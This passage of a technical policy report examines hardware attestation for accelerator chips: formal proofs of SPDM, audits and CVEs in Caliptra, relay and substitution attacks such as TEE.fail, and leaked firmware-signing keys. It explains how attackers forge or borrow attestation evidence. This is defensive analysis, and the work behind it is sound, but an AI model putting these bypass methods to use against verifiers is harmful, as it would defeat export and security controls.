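A joint model could also have missed the attack if it had described pre-shared key mode as a fixed sequence in which the finishing message always follows the matching opening. That description would have been natural in other tools, but it assumes what the component failed to check. Cremers and colleagues instead wrote a separate rule for each step a component can take, with the conditions that the standard sets for that step. They suggest revisiting proofs about other large protocols, including those for payment cards and Bluetooth, for the same hidden assumption.

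Even with the right model, Tamarin's automatic mode didn't find the attack within four hours. The team found it by steering the search by hand.

A regulator told that a protocol is "formally verified" should therefore ask which of the protocol's modes the model included and whether the model allowed steps in an unexpected order.

### What remains outside the proofs

The proofs cover only the protocol's design, so a programming error can still let an attacker take control of a component that implements it. They also assume that honest devices keep their private keys secret. In both studies, the attacker can obtain a false certificate in a victim's name, but the guarantees for certificate mode apply only to keys that the honest device generated.

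A component could also send false measurements. The models treat a measurement as just a piece of data, and the proof establishes only that it arrives as the component sent it.

The proofs also can't rule out a physical swap. Cremers and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that SPDM authenticates keys rather than devices. They recommended including device identifiers in the signed transcripts, but even a signed identifier wouldn't prove which slot a chip is in. DMTF warns of a related gap in pre-shared key mode, where nothing in the handshake links the session to an earlier signed answer, so a requester could check the signature of one component and then open a session with another. DMTF advises against opening such a session unless something else binds it to the signed answer, but doesn't specify how to bind them.

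Finally, Tamarin checks only the properties its users specify. The SPDM specification states its security goals informally, so the researchers had to formalize them. They didn't include a limit on the age of a measurement or any property about a chip's location. They also left for later work detailed analysis of attacks that push the two sides towards weaker cryptography.

### DICE, Caliptra and newer versions of SPDM

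Formal verification of code, as in the DICE* implementation, can rule out programming errors that Tamarin can't detect, because its models contain no program code. But verified code could still contain the same flaw as libspdm if the specification of an SPDM component doesn't forbid switching modes.

The SPDM proofs also don't cover Caliptra's internal design. They assume that the component's key stays secret, which Caliptra's key vault and boot code are meant to ensure. The DPE would need its own model, as Mihalcea suggested.

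Versions 1.3 and 1.4 of SPDM contain the fix, but the 2024 proof covers version 1.2 with the fix added. It doesn't cover later features such as event notifications. Cremers and colleagues were particularly concerned that version 1.3 added more ways to install keys while the protocol is running. The proof also excludes the ML-KEM key exchange in version 1.4. Researchers who proposed a similar exchange for SPDM before 2023 left its security analysis to future work.

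Manufacturer-defined messages are another gap. SPDM places few restrictions on them, and according to Cremers and colleagues, one badly designed message can break most of the protocol's guarantees. The Open Compute Project's draft for owner-issued identities relies on such messages, so it needs its own analysis.

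## Code audits and disclosed flaws in roots of trust and protocol software

In a code audit, a few specialists read and test a product's real code for a fixed number of days. They can find programming errors that the SPDM proofs don't cover, such as a missing range check. Unlike a proof, an audit can't rule out a whole class of attack, because the auditors may have missed something.

### The SAFE programme

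The Open Compute Project introduced its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (SAFE) in 2023 to give firmware reviews a common method. A manufacturer hires a firm from an approved list, and the firm starts by checking or writing a threat model for the device. The review has up to three scopes, each building on the one before. The table is based on *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), a guide from the security firm NCC Group.

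| Scope | What the reviewers look for | Example from NCC Group's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws that could compromise one component | Reading the code that handles commands and cryptography |
| 2 | Flaws in how components work together | An unclear boundary that let a device's main system or its protected environment exploit the other |
| 3 | Weak resistance to physical attack | Fault injection against secure boot, which the team found plausible after a short test |

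For a root of trust, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends a review of the circuit description as well as physical tests.

The manufacturer receives a confidential report, fixes what it can and asks for a retest. The public sees only a digitally signed short-form report, and only if the manufacturer requests one. The short-form report covers one firmware release on one product and lists hashes of the reviewed firmware, the scope of the review and any issues that remain open. If it lists no open issues, readers can't tell whether the reviewers found none or found 20 that the manufacturer fixed.

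Kondziela and colleagues say SAFE has no pass mark, but other descriptions make it sound more like a certificate. Microsoft says the reviewer attests to the component's quality, and the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* promises reviewed devices an "approved product" listing and a logo. An export rule that required a SAFE review would have to specify the review's scope, the firmware release and the most serious unresolved issue allowed.

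### NCC Group's audit of Caliptra

NCC Group published its full report on Caliptra 0.9, *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023). Two consultants spent 30 person-days in August and September 2023 reviewing the boot ROM, the first-stage firmware and the runtime firmware. The circuit description was out of scope, but they consulted it when needed.

They reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. Eleven concerned the DPE and seven the ROM.

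One of the high-risk flaws was in the ROM code that checks firmware before starting it. The ROM hashed the firmware with a circuit that it shared with the rest of the chip, and it confirmed in two separate steps that it had sole use of that circuit. Malicious code elsewhere on the chip could exploit the gap between the steps. The ROM might then check the hash of clean firmware but start a malicious image. Caliptra's certificates would probably have identified that image as genuine, because the hash that passed the check was the clean firmware's. The developers removed the flaw by having the ROM use a hash circuit that only Caliptra can access.

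The other high-risk flaw could make an uncompromised chip fail attestation. The DPE keeps its records in a tree, and a new entry in one branch could change a setting that affected the others. The DPE could then certify one public key and sign the next challenge with a key that didn't match it, so a verifier would reject the answer.

A third group of findings concerned fault injection. Caliptra's software counts function calls and adds random delays to make such attacks harder. But the developers had to mark each protected function by hand, and they had missed the one that decides whether to check the SVN. Kisliakov and colleagues compared this work to "playing whack-a-mole" and recommended adding defences in hardware. Software defences only lower the success rate of each attempt, and an attacker who holds the device, as a chip's owner does, can keep trying.

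NCC Group found one more flaw when it retested the code in October. According to the report's summary, the developers fixed everything, but the report's table lists 25 findings as fixed and one informational finding as an accepted risk. The ROM corrections were in time for the first full release, version 1.0, which came out the following year.

Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors except in blocks that the programmer marks as unsafe. The auditors reported that there were hundreds of these blocks, too many to read in the time available, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach. They found only one memory error, with low impact. They also disclosed that they had to work from an outdated draft of the DPE specification, because the current one was private to members of the Trusted Computing Group.

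### Reviews since 2023

The evidence about later versions is less complete. CHIPS Alliance claimed in 2025 that Caliptra's circuit description, ROM and firmware had all been through SAFE audits, and Bryankel adds that outside firms carry out formal verification. Neither specifies which versions the SAFE reviewers examined, so a buyer of a chip with Caliptra 2.1 should ask for the report on that version. An audit of the MCU's software kit was still only planned.

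A chip maker also can't claim to use Caliptra until its product has completed a trademark audit, according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. Many chip makers combine the two reviews.

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents the threat models of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT and had them audit the code. Some agents looked for flaws, another tried to refute each finding, and another wrote a test to reproduce it in the project's own test system. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime firmware.

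MacDonald and colleagues' count of 64 includes missing safeguards that matter only to an attacker with another capability, and flaws that only make the root of trust unavailable, so not all 64 are ways to break into a chip. One of the lead authors works on Caliptra, which helps explain the access to maintainers but makes the study less independent. Still, the 37 confirmed bugs in the runtime firmware suggest that earlier reviews missed a lot.

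The agents also missed many bugs. The team tested them on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, all fixed after the AI models' training data ended. The best model found 17. A weaker one found 18 at first, but its review stages wrongly dismissed eight of them. In five repeated scans with the weaker model, 16 of 25 issues turned up only once, so a single clean scan is weak evidence that the code is sound.

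Caspia Technologies (2026) claimed 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority findings in Caliptra's circuit description. This claim deserves less weight because Caspia made it in a press release for its own analysis tool, without naming a Caliptra version or reporting confirmation from the maintainers.

### Caliptra's security advisories

The Caliptra project can issue its own CVE entries. The table covers five from June to August 2026. Four come from the OSV database: *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), *CVE-2026-6458* (2026), *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) and *CVE-2026-11836* (2026). The fifth, *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), comes from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Only the NVD entry describes the effect on attestation, so the last column's answers for the other four are inferences.

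| Flaw | Cause | Possible effect | Would attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5818 (June) | The runtime firmware misread the result of a function | An update without a restart could bypass the check on the MCU's firmware | Depends on which hash Caliptra recorded |
| 6458 (June) | An integrity code could leave out the first data processed | Altered data could pass as genuine | No, the firmware is unchanged |
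| 7328 (July) | Some commands didn't check memory addresses | A privileged local attacker could make Caliptra unavailable | Only as a missing answer |
| 11835 (August) | The ROM didn't check where an update was stored | Compromised MCU firmware could alter Caliptra's firmware after the check | No, it vouches for the original firmware |
| 11836 (August) | A permission to unlock debugging wasn't tied to one chip | Someone with access to the chip maker's signing service could unlock an unintended chip | Probably, because debug mode replaces the normal keys |

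CVE-2026-11835 is the most important of these for a verifier. Like the 2023 ROM flaw, it arises because the code Caliptra checks can differ from the code it runs. It affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 in subsystem mode. NVD lists a severity of only 5.6 out of 10, partly because the attacker must already control the MCU's firmware. The score doesn't reflect how much a remote party relies on the evidence. A regulator could receive a fresh, valid signature over the hash of firmware that the chip is no longer running.

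An owner would still need to bypass the signatures that protect the MCU's firmware. But CVE-2026-5818 was a flaw in that protection, so a verifier should also require a runtime release that fixes it. OSV is inconsistent about which release that is. Its description lists 2.0.1 as affected, but the version range it extracted automatically from that description lists 2.0.1 as the fix. A tool that read only the range would accept 2.0.1, which may still be vulnerable.

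### Similar flaws in other products

In 2023, DMTF also corrected an input-checking error in libspdm (CVE-2023-32690). The requester accepted a timing value from a component without checking its range, then used it to calculate how long to wait for an answer. A malicious component could therefore interfere with the software that was checking it. Attestation does not detect this kind of attack, because the measurements describe the component and not the requester.

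Google researchers found that the ROM code that loads microcode on AMD processors checked signatures with an unsuitable hash function, and AMD disclosed the flaw as CVE-2024-56161 in February 2025. Someone with administrator access could load microcode that AMD hadn't signed and undermine the protection of confidential virtual machines. On an unpatched processor, such a machine could still have passed attestation, because microcode runs beneath the software that the attestation report describes. AMD's fix included new microcode, and a verifier can require the corrected patch level.

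Supermicro's BMCs had a different weakness in the same kind of check. In September 2025 the security firm Binarly reported two ways to defeat their firmware validation, one of which bypassed a fix from January. The validation code used a table inside the update itself to determine which parts to check, and an attacker with administrator access to the BMC could supply a false table. A separate security chip would detect the altered firmware if it hashed the entire flash memory, but would report the firmware as valid if it relied on the same table.

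An attacker may be able to take over a BMC without altering its firmware. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium described such a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware. It let an attacker who could reach the management interface bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers. The BMC was still running genuine firmware, so every measurement matched its reference value. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

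An attacker may also be able to alter the root of trust itself. Cisco built the root of trust for its routers and other equipment in an FPGA, a chip whose circuits depend on a configuration file. In May 2019 the firm Red Balloon Security disclosed that an intruder with full control of the device's operating system could modify this file in flash memory and disable the boot checks (CVE-2019-1649). Evidence from a root of trust modified this way would be worthless, because the attacker would control the part that produces it. Detecting the change would take a second root of trust that measured the FPGA's configuration, like the external security chip in NVIDIA's switch tray.

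### Why flaws in boot ROM last longer

After a manufacturer fixes a flaw in updatable firmware, verifiers can reject the old SVN. But updates can't change the boot ROM, so a flaw there persists in every deployed device, as MacDonald and colleagues point out. If that flaw exposes the UDS, a firmware update can't restore trust in the chip.

Manufacturers can sometimes limit the damage. AMD could protect processors with flawed ROM code by having them load corrected microcode at start-up. Exploiting CVE-2026-11835 requires the MCU to have access to unprotected memory from which Caliptra loads its firmware, so a chip maker whose design can restrict that access may be able to block the attack. If neither remedy is available, a verifier has to keep a list of affected ROM versions and give less weight to evidence from chips that use them. A cloud company can replace these chips over time, but a regulator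 has much less control over chips that are already abroad.

### One design in many chips

Open code attracts reviewers. NCC Group, MacDonald and colleagues, and the projects' maintainers all worked on the same files, and a correction can reach every manufacturer that uses them. Buyers can also compile the published firmware and compare its hash with a chip's measurement, if the build gives the same result each time. With closed firmware, they have to trust the manufacturer's reference value.

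Academics have used this access to test the hardware design. In *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked Caliptra's post-quantum signature circuit by analysing its power consumption. Reading firmware would not reveal this kind of weakness. According to Bryankel, the circuit in Caliptra 2.1 has countermeasures against such attacks.

The main argument against a shared design is that one flaw can affect chips from several competitors. If a GPU, a network card and a CPU contain the same faulty ROM, an attacker may be able to falsify the evidence from all three, and comparing their reports won't reveal the forgery. Attackers can read the code too and run the same AI tools on it. They may notice a fix in the public code before chip makers have delivered it to customers.

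Closed code has the same problem. Several server makers use AMI's MegaRAC firmware, so the login flaw reached products from different brands, and outsiders had less chance to review the code than they would with open source. Open source seems better for finding flaws, but a server also needs some variety to limit the effect of the flaws that remain, such as a second root of trust with different code. On some NVIDIA boards, for example, a Microchip controller checks the FSP's firmware.

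## Laboratory evidence on substitution: when one genuine component answers for another

A substitution attack can succeed even if every chip works exactly as designed. Four cases are easy to confuse:

| Case | What happens | Is the signed report true? | Standards that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed answer | A genuine part in another machine signs the response | Yes, but about a different part | PCIe device assignment and link encryption |
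| Moved part | Someone takes a genuine part out of its registered machine and installs it elsewhere | Yes, but the verifier's record of its place is out of date | Platform certificates |
| Copied key | Someone extracts a part's private key and signs with it on other hardware | It can be entirely false | DICE and Caliptra, which try to prevent the copying |
| Altered board | A genuine chip sits among parts that somebody has replaced or modified | Yes, but it covers only the chip | Platform certificates, and SPDM for neighbouring parts that support it |

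Relaying an answer or moving a part leaves the private key inside one chip, so a verifier that tracks identities won't count that chip twice. If an attacker copies the key, several devices can use it at once, and none of these standards lets a verifier distinguish the copy from the original. Altering the board involves no impersonation, but the changed parts may still interfere with the genuine chip.

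### A GPU in machine B answers for machine A

Suppose a verifier wants to check the GPU in machine A and sends it the nonce 83f1. Software on machine A forwards the nonce to machine B, where a genuine GPU signs a report. Machine A returns that report as its own. The verifier then runs its checks (the values are invented):

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead to NVIDIA's root, and none is revoked | Pass, because B's GPU is genuine |
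| The signature matches the certified key | Pass |
| The report contains the nonce 83f1 | Pass, because B's GPU received the real nonce |
| The firmware measurements match the reference values | Pass |
| The GPU that signed is in machine A | The report contains nothing to check |

Evidence from machine A's CPU doesn't by itself show that the other chip is in machine A. If the CPU also signs a report containing the nonce 83f1, the two valid signatures prove that both chips received the challenge, but machine A can forward a challenge to any chip it can reach, including one in another machine.

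The same problem occurs with ordinary encrypted web connections. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a client that checks a server's identity and attestation, but the identity belongs to one endpoint and the attestation to another. An attacker at the first endpoint can read the client's request and forward it to the genuine service, so the client still gets the result it expected.

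Binding would expose the swap. Suppose the protected virtual machine on A opens an encrypted session with its GPU, and both chips include a hash of that session's public keys in their reports. The CPU's report contains the hash 6ac0. B's GPU has no session with that virtual machine, so its report contains a different value, such as f215. The verifier therefore rejects the pair.

### The TEE.fail experiment

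*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, demonstrated this kind of substitution against NVIDIA's confidential computing. The team, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, disclosed it in October 2025.

Researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. With this device and control of the operating system, they obtained attestation keys from a fifth-generation Intel Xeon system that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for protected virtual machines that didn't exist. They also recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor.

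The GPU test used dstack, Phala Network's software for running applications in Intel's protected virtual machines. The test combined the forged CPU evidence with a GPU report from a different computer, and the combination passed. Two applications, a notebook server and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without protection.

Substitution was possible because NVIDIA's reports weren't tied to a particular protected virtual machine, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025). The researchers told users that they didn't need to own a GPU, because they could borrow a report from someone else's.

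The result is strong evidence of a design gap, but it doesn't show that anyone has exploited the gap against real customers. According to Goodin, the team attacked its own copies of the services. The researchers' poster doesn't name the GPU model that produced the borrowed report, but other models with the same report format should have the same weakness, because it comes from information missing from the report.

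The CPU key mattered because the GPU relies on software in the protected virtual machine, and only the CPU's evidence shows that this software is unaltered. If an attacker can forge that evidence, the GPU's report cannot show whether the software has been changed.

A regulator could be worse off than the customers in this experiment if it accepted GPU reports from an ordinary program on the owner's operating system, without CPU evidence. The owner could then relay another GPU's report without extracting any key.

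### How the chip makers replied

All three companies pointed to physical security. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company still treats such attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason.

NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. Citing TDX is not very reassuring, since the attack began by forging TDX evidence. Goodin also found that NVIDIA had claimed its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

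Security specialist Bruce Schneier rejected the general defence, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to address. A chip maker can reasonably limit what it promises, but a regulator then can't rely on the chip for protection the maker has excluded.

### Blackwell, Vera Rubin and current CPUs

It is unclear whether newer GPUs have closed the gap. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance of eight B200s with an Intel Xeon 6 processor but did not audit security. They describe attestation on this system as a CPU report together with a GPU report. This description doesn't establish whether either report identifies the other.

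The server also used an older way to move data between the CPU and GPUs. The driver encrypted the data in software and placed it in a shared buffer outside the protected memory. This reached about 10 GB per second per GPU, because only one CPU core encrypted data at a time. Traffic between the GPUs was also encrypted, which protects the data but doesn't prove which server the GPUs are in.

The CPUs are a longer-lasting problem. Intel's announcement says the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, which include the CPU family in the B200 test. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel indicated a microcode update can't change the memory encryption. Servers with these processors will probably remain exposed to an owner with the right equipment until the processors are replaced.

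In May 2026, Red Hat still described confidential computing on Rubin as coming "in the future". Vera is NVIDIA's own CPU, so NVIDIA could make the CPU's and GPU's reports refer to each other without waiting for Intel or AMD. Outsiders would still have to test whether it has done so, and whether Vera's memory encryption resists the same kind of attack.

### Which remedy addresses which case

The table assumes that each remedy works as designed and that nobody has forged the CPU's evidence.

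| Remedy | Relayed answer | Moved part | Copied key | Altered board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session keys in both reports | Exposes a report from outside the session | No | No | No |
| PCIe device assignment and link encryption | Exposes a part outside the protected connection | No | No | Protects data on the link |
| Platform certificate | No | Exposes a missing or added part, if someone checks the real parts | No | Exposes replacements for listed parts |
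| Inventory of keys and serial numbers | Exposes an answer from an unexpected part | Only if the part answers from its new machine | Only if the same key appears twice | No |
| Response-time limit | Exposes a distant part | Exposes a distant part | Exposes a distant copy | No |
| Physical inspection | Yes, with a suitable test | Yes | Sometimes | Exposes visible changes |

### Session keys and the PCIe standards

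Including session keys would stop an attacker from borrowing a report made for another session. But machine A could open its session with B's GPU over a network, and both reports would then contain 6ac0. The customer might not mind, because their data would still be encrypted all the way to a genuine GPU, but a regulator would still have the wrong location.

Putting one report inside the other is a weaker form of binding. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places NVIDIA's report in a field that the CPU signs and describes the result as a single cryptographic proof. The CPU's signature proves that the virtual machine had a copy of the GPU's report when it requested the signature. A verifier still has to trust the virtual machine's software to establish that the GPU was attached, and someone with a stolen CPU key could sign a borrowed GPU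 report in the same way.

An IETF draft defines a common format for the results of checking an Intel virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is meant for parties that need proof that the components are cryptographically bound. The format can record the result of such a check, but the chips still have to provide the evidence.

Two PCIe standards create a more direct connection. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates the packets between the CPU's PCIe port and a device. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a protected virtual machine:

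1. A trusted module on the host authenticates the device over SPDM.
2. The module sets up the link encryption keys at both ends.
3. The device locks its configuration.
4. The virtual machine checks the device's identity, measurements and configuration, then accepts or rejects it.

If the host later changes a locked setting, the device stops the protected connection. Intel calls its support for this process TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. The CPU, the device and the software all have to support it. Gu and colleagues couldn't test the feature on their H100 server, and the shared buffers in the B200 test suggest that the B200 server wasn't using the feature for its data either.

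Device assignment would make it much harder for a remote intruder to swap a GPU unnoticed. However, an outside verifier learns the result through the CPU's evidence, so someone with a stolen CPU key could claim that the assignment took place. Link encryption proves only that both ends have the right keys. It doesn't limit the length of the connection, and PCIe traffic already passes through switches and retimers.

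### Platform certificates and inventories

A platform certificate is a signed list of the parts in a machine. In the Trusted Computing Group's format, the manufacturer can list each part's maker, model and serial number, and link the list to the machine's TPM. A later certificate can record changes, such as a replacement GPU.

The most direct standard for detecting a moved part or an altered board uses a signed list of parts, but the list describes the machine as it was assembled, and someone must still compare it with the parts present today. If the host's software makes the comparison, an owner can alter that software or copy the expected serial numbers. A signed answer from each part is better evidence, but many small parts can't provide one, and an owner can still relay the answer from a genuine part elsewhere. The TPM may also be removable.

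*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a related substitution, which it calls a mix-and-match attack. The attacker runs a protected virtual machine on its own hardware but forwards the TPM requests to a server in a reputable data centre. The verifier receives a genuine CPU report and a genuine TPM report, but they come from machines in different buildings.

Rezabek and colleagues' remedy is to link the two reports. On a cloud provider's virtual machines, the verifier compares measurements that appear in both. On a rented physical server, the CPU's report also contains a hash of the key that signs the TPM evidence, and the server can use that key only after starting the expected software. The second method is stronger because two machines running the same software can produce the same measurements. They built a prototype on Google Cloud and proved in a formal model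 that it resists relays by a malicious host.

The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware and that the cloud provider issues honest certificates. The prototype binds a virtual machine to a chassis, so extending the binding to a GPU would require another link.

Intel has proposed a simpler statement of ownership, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, it would let an operator sign a CPU's identifier to confirm that the operator controls the machine. A factory reset would give the CPU a new identifier and invalidate the old endorsement. According to the post, the tools weren't yet available and nobody had announced an AMD equivalent. The endorsement would identify who claims to have the machine, but the verifier would still have to trust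 that operator about the machine's location.

An inventory can be useful without a new standard. If the verifier has recorded that machine A should contain the GPU with key 4be2, it will reject an answer from the GPU in machine B, whose key is 9d07. But the owner could move the registered GPU to machine B and relay its answers through A, and the record would still match.

Services affected by TEE.fail have mostly adopted inventories or similar restrictions. According to the forum post, every network that published a response either already controlled which operators could join or added such controls afterwards. Chuang and colleagues likewise suggest accepting only specific CPUs known to be in secure places. Such a list blocks a key stolen from an unlisted CPU, but not one stolen by the owner of a listed CPU.

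### Response times and physical inspection

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If T is the measured response time and P is the shortest time the chip needs to process the challenge, the chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200 km/ms × (T − P) / 2

Suppose signing takes between 5 and 6 milliseconds. The verifier has to allow 6 milliseconds, so whenever the chip finishes in 5, a relay can use the spare millisecond to reach a GPU up to 100 km away. A cable to a machine 100 metres away adds only about one microsecond, which the variation in signing time would hide.

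Timing limits can help test whether a chip is in roughly the right region, as some proposed location checks do, but they can't easily show which server it is in. The limit could be tighter if the chip were designed to answer a simple timed challenge before computing its signature, which takes longer.

Timing can also help identify the GPU itself. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small differences in memory speed to identify a GPU, and combines them with measurements of its network location. The method needs no manufacturer's key, so in principle it could help distinguish a physical GPU from other hardware with a copied key. It may be harder to use in confidential mode, where Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA restricts precise timers to prevent information leaks.

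Physical inspection covers the most cases. An inspector could disconnect a machine from the outside network and repeat the challenge from a laptop, which should make a relay to another site fail. To rule out a relay within the building, the inspector could switch off one GPU and check whether the machine still returns responses signed with that GPU's key. If it does, the key is in use somewhere else.

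Even a good inspection can only establish the state of the hardware on the day it takes place. It requires access and trained staff, and an inspector may miss a modified chip inside a normal package. Proof of Cloud, a registry that shares its name with the study by Rezabek and colleagues, already uses human witnesses to confirm who controls particular CPUs. According to the forum post, checking each CPU this way doesn't scale. A regulator could inspect a random sample and use seals to make later changes easier to detect.

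### Why the owner is the harder adversary

A remote intruder who controls the host's software can redirect messages but can't attach a device to the memory or move a GPU to another building. The intruder also has to avoid the owner's network monitoring. Device assignment, an inventory and ordinary building security make the intruder's task much harder.

The owner can do all of these things openly. It can also choose which parts to register and run a private cable between two machines. An owner with thousands of genuine GPUs doesn't need to get a report from someone else's GPU.

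Several of the remedies assume the owner is honest. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party because it would lose more in reputation and future business from an attack than it could gain. That is reasonable for a large cloud company serving a bank, but much less convincing for a company that wants to hide the location of its own restricted chips.

The lack of independent parties makes this worse. Rezabek et al. (2026) note that in a conventional cloud, the hardware provider, host manager and virtual machine operator are usually the same company or bound by contract. A regulator could therefore be inspecting a company that also signs the ownership statement, maintains the inventory and runs the software that collects the evidence.

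Even if responses are relayed, a regulator that has registered 1,000 keys and receives a valid response to a fresh challenge for each one can conclude that 1,000 working chips are somewhere within reach of the owner's network, provided that nobody has copied the keys. To establish that the chips are in the declared building, the regulator needs evidence that the owner doesn't control.

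## Case reports of leaked and stolen signing keys, and the risk of compelled signing

Attestation relies on the manufacturer to keep its signing keys secret and to sign only genuine firmware, devices and reference values. Thieves can copy a key, and a government could order the manufacturer to sign something false even if the manufacturer never hands over the key.

### What each key permits

| Key | What a thief can do with it | How to recover |
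|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Make altered firmware boot | Switch the chips to a spare key, if they have one, and block the old key |
| Device certificate authority's key | Make false devices appear genuine | Revoke the authority's certificate and certify the genuine devices again |
| Reference-value key | Make bad firmware match the published values | Revoke the key and sign the correct values with a new one |
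| One device's key | Impersonate that device | Revoke its certificate, and replace the chip if the key comes from a UDS that can't change |
| Key that a batch of devices shares | Impersonate any device in the batch | Revoke the whole batch, honest devices included |

A thief may need both the firmware-signing key and the reference-value key to deceive a verifier. The firmware-signing key lets them get altered firmware past secure boot, but the firmware's hash won't match any reference value. They could use the reference-value key to make the verifier expect that hash, but the chip won't start the altered firmware unless they can also sign it. This protection fails if the altered code includes the stage that takes the measurements. Raising the SVN doesn't help after a firmware-signing key is stolen, because the thief can put any SVN in the images they sign.

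To recertify genuine devices after a signing key is stolen, the manufacturer needs a list of their public keys from before the theft. It can't rely on the dates in the certificates, because a thief can backdate forged certificates.

### Leaked boot and driver keys

Most of the figures below come from *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025), a review by the firmware security company Binarly. Intel Boot Guard, which appears in three of the cases, checks the first block of a computer's firmware before the processor runs it.

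| Case | Keys exposed | Known extent | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, early 2022 | Two certificates for signing Windows drivers | Windows computers that accept old driver signatures | None when signed malware appeared a day later |
| LC/FC, October 2022 | Five Boot Guard keys and one for Intel's sensor hub | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel | Boot Guard keys still in use in 2023 |
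| MSI, spring 2023 | Four Boot Guard keys, 27 keys for firmware images and one Intel OEM key | 116, 57 and 14 products respectively | May take years or be impossible |
| PKfail, disclosed July 2024 | 22 untrusted test keys, at least one of them leaked | Almost 850 devices | One device at a time |
| Clevo, 2025 | Two Boot Guard keys | At least 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices | No public remedy by October 2025 |

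The ransomware group Money Message attacked MSI, a maker of motherboards and gaming computers, in March or April 2023 (accounts differ) and published 1.5 terabytes of its data. Binarly's first analysis, *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), put the number of products affected by the leaked Boot Guard keys at 166. The later review and Duo, a security company that covered the leak, both give 116, so 166 is probably a mistake.

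The Intel OEM key may be the most worrying of the three types. According to Binarly, it can sign parts of the firmware as well as permissions to unlock debugging, and it turned up on devices from HP, Lenovo and others. Binarly suspects it was a leftover from development. Binarly also claimed that the leak affected Supermicro, but Supermicro told PC Gamer that its review had found no affected products (*Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*).

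Binarly compared MSI's published firmware releases and found no sign that the intruders had planted malicious code. But others can still use the leaked keys. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani found newly released firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys, even without counting Clevo's.

Clevo, which builds laptops that other companies sell under their own names, left its private keys in a public update package. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025), besides the keys, an attacker needs to be able to write to the computer's flash memory, through physical access or a privileged update tool. The machine's owner already has both of these, which a remote intruder may have trouble getting.

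### PKfail and the NVIDIA certificates

The Platform Key is the top key of UEFI Secure Boot. Anyone with its private half and administrator access to a computer can change which boot software it accepts. Computer makers are supposed to generate this key themselves. But AMI, which supplies firmware to many of them, included test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST" in its sample code, and some makers shipped products with those keys.

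Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports untrusted keys in more than 10% of the firmware images it examined. The oldest image dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024, although a public warning about the problem had appeared in 2016. After the disclosure, people uploaded 10,095 images to Binarly's free checking service. About 8% contained an untrusted key, and the affected devices included cash machines and voting machines (Matrosov and Pagani, 2024, conference slides).

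Binarly found the private half of only one of the 22 keys. The private key was on GitHub, protected by a weak password, from January 2023 until AMI had the last copies taken down that June. Binarly appears to have found this key in 364 products, from gaming laptops to server motherboards. The key's certificate expired in November 2021, but manufacturers were still releasing firmware with it in June 2024.

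No central authority could revoke these keys. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that UEFI firmware checks a key only against its own local database, so someone has to update each computer, either with new firmware or with a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the key. Intel replied that it no longer supported its affected products. Publicity helped with new products, since Matrosov and Pagani found no affected devices among those released in early 2025.

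In the NVIDIA case, the extortion group LAPSUS$ published stolen company data that included two signing certificates. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows makes an exception for old drivers so that computers keep working after a certificate expires. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* explains that the exception covers certificates from before 29 July 2015, and that one of the two predated the cutoff by two days. Blocking the certificates could also have blocked genuine NVIDIA drivers, which may have made Microsoft reluctant to act. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the certificates could sign GPU firmware or certify a GPU.

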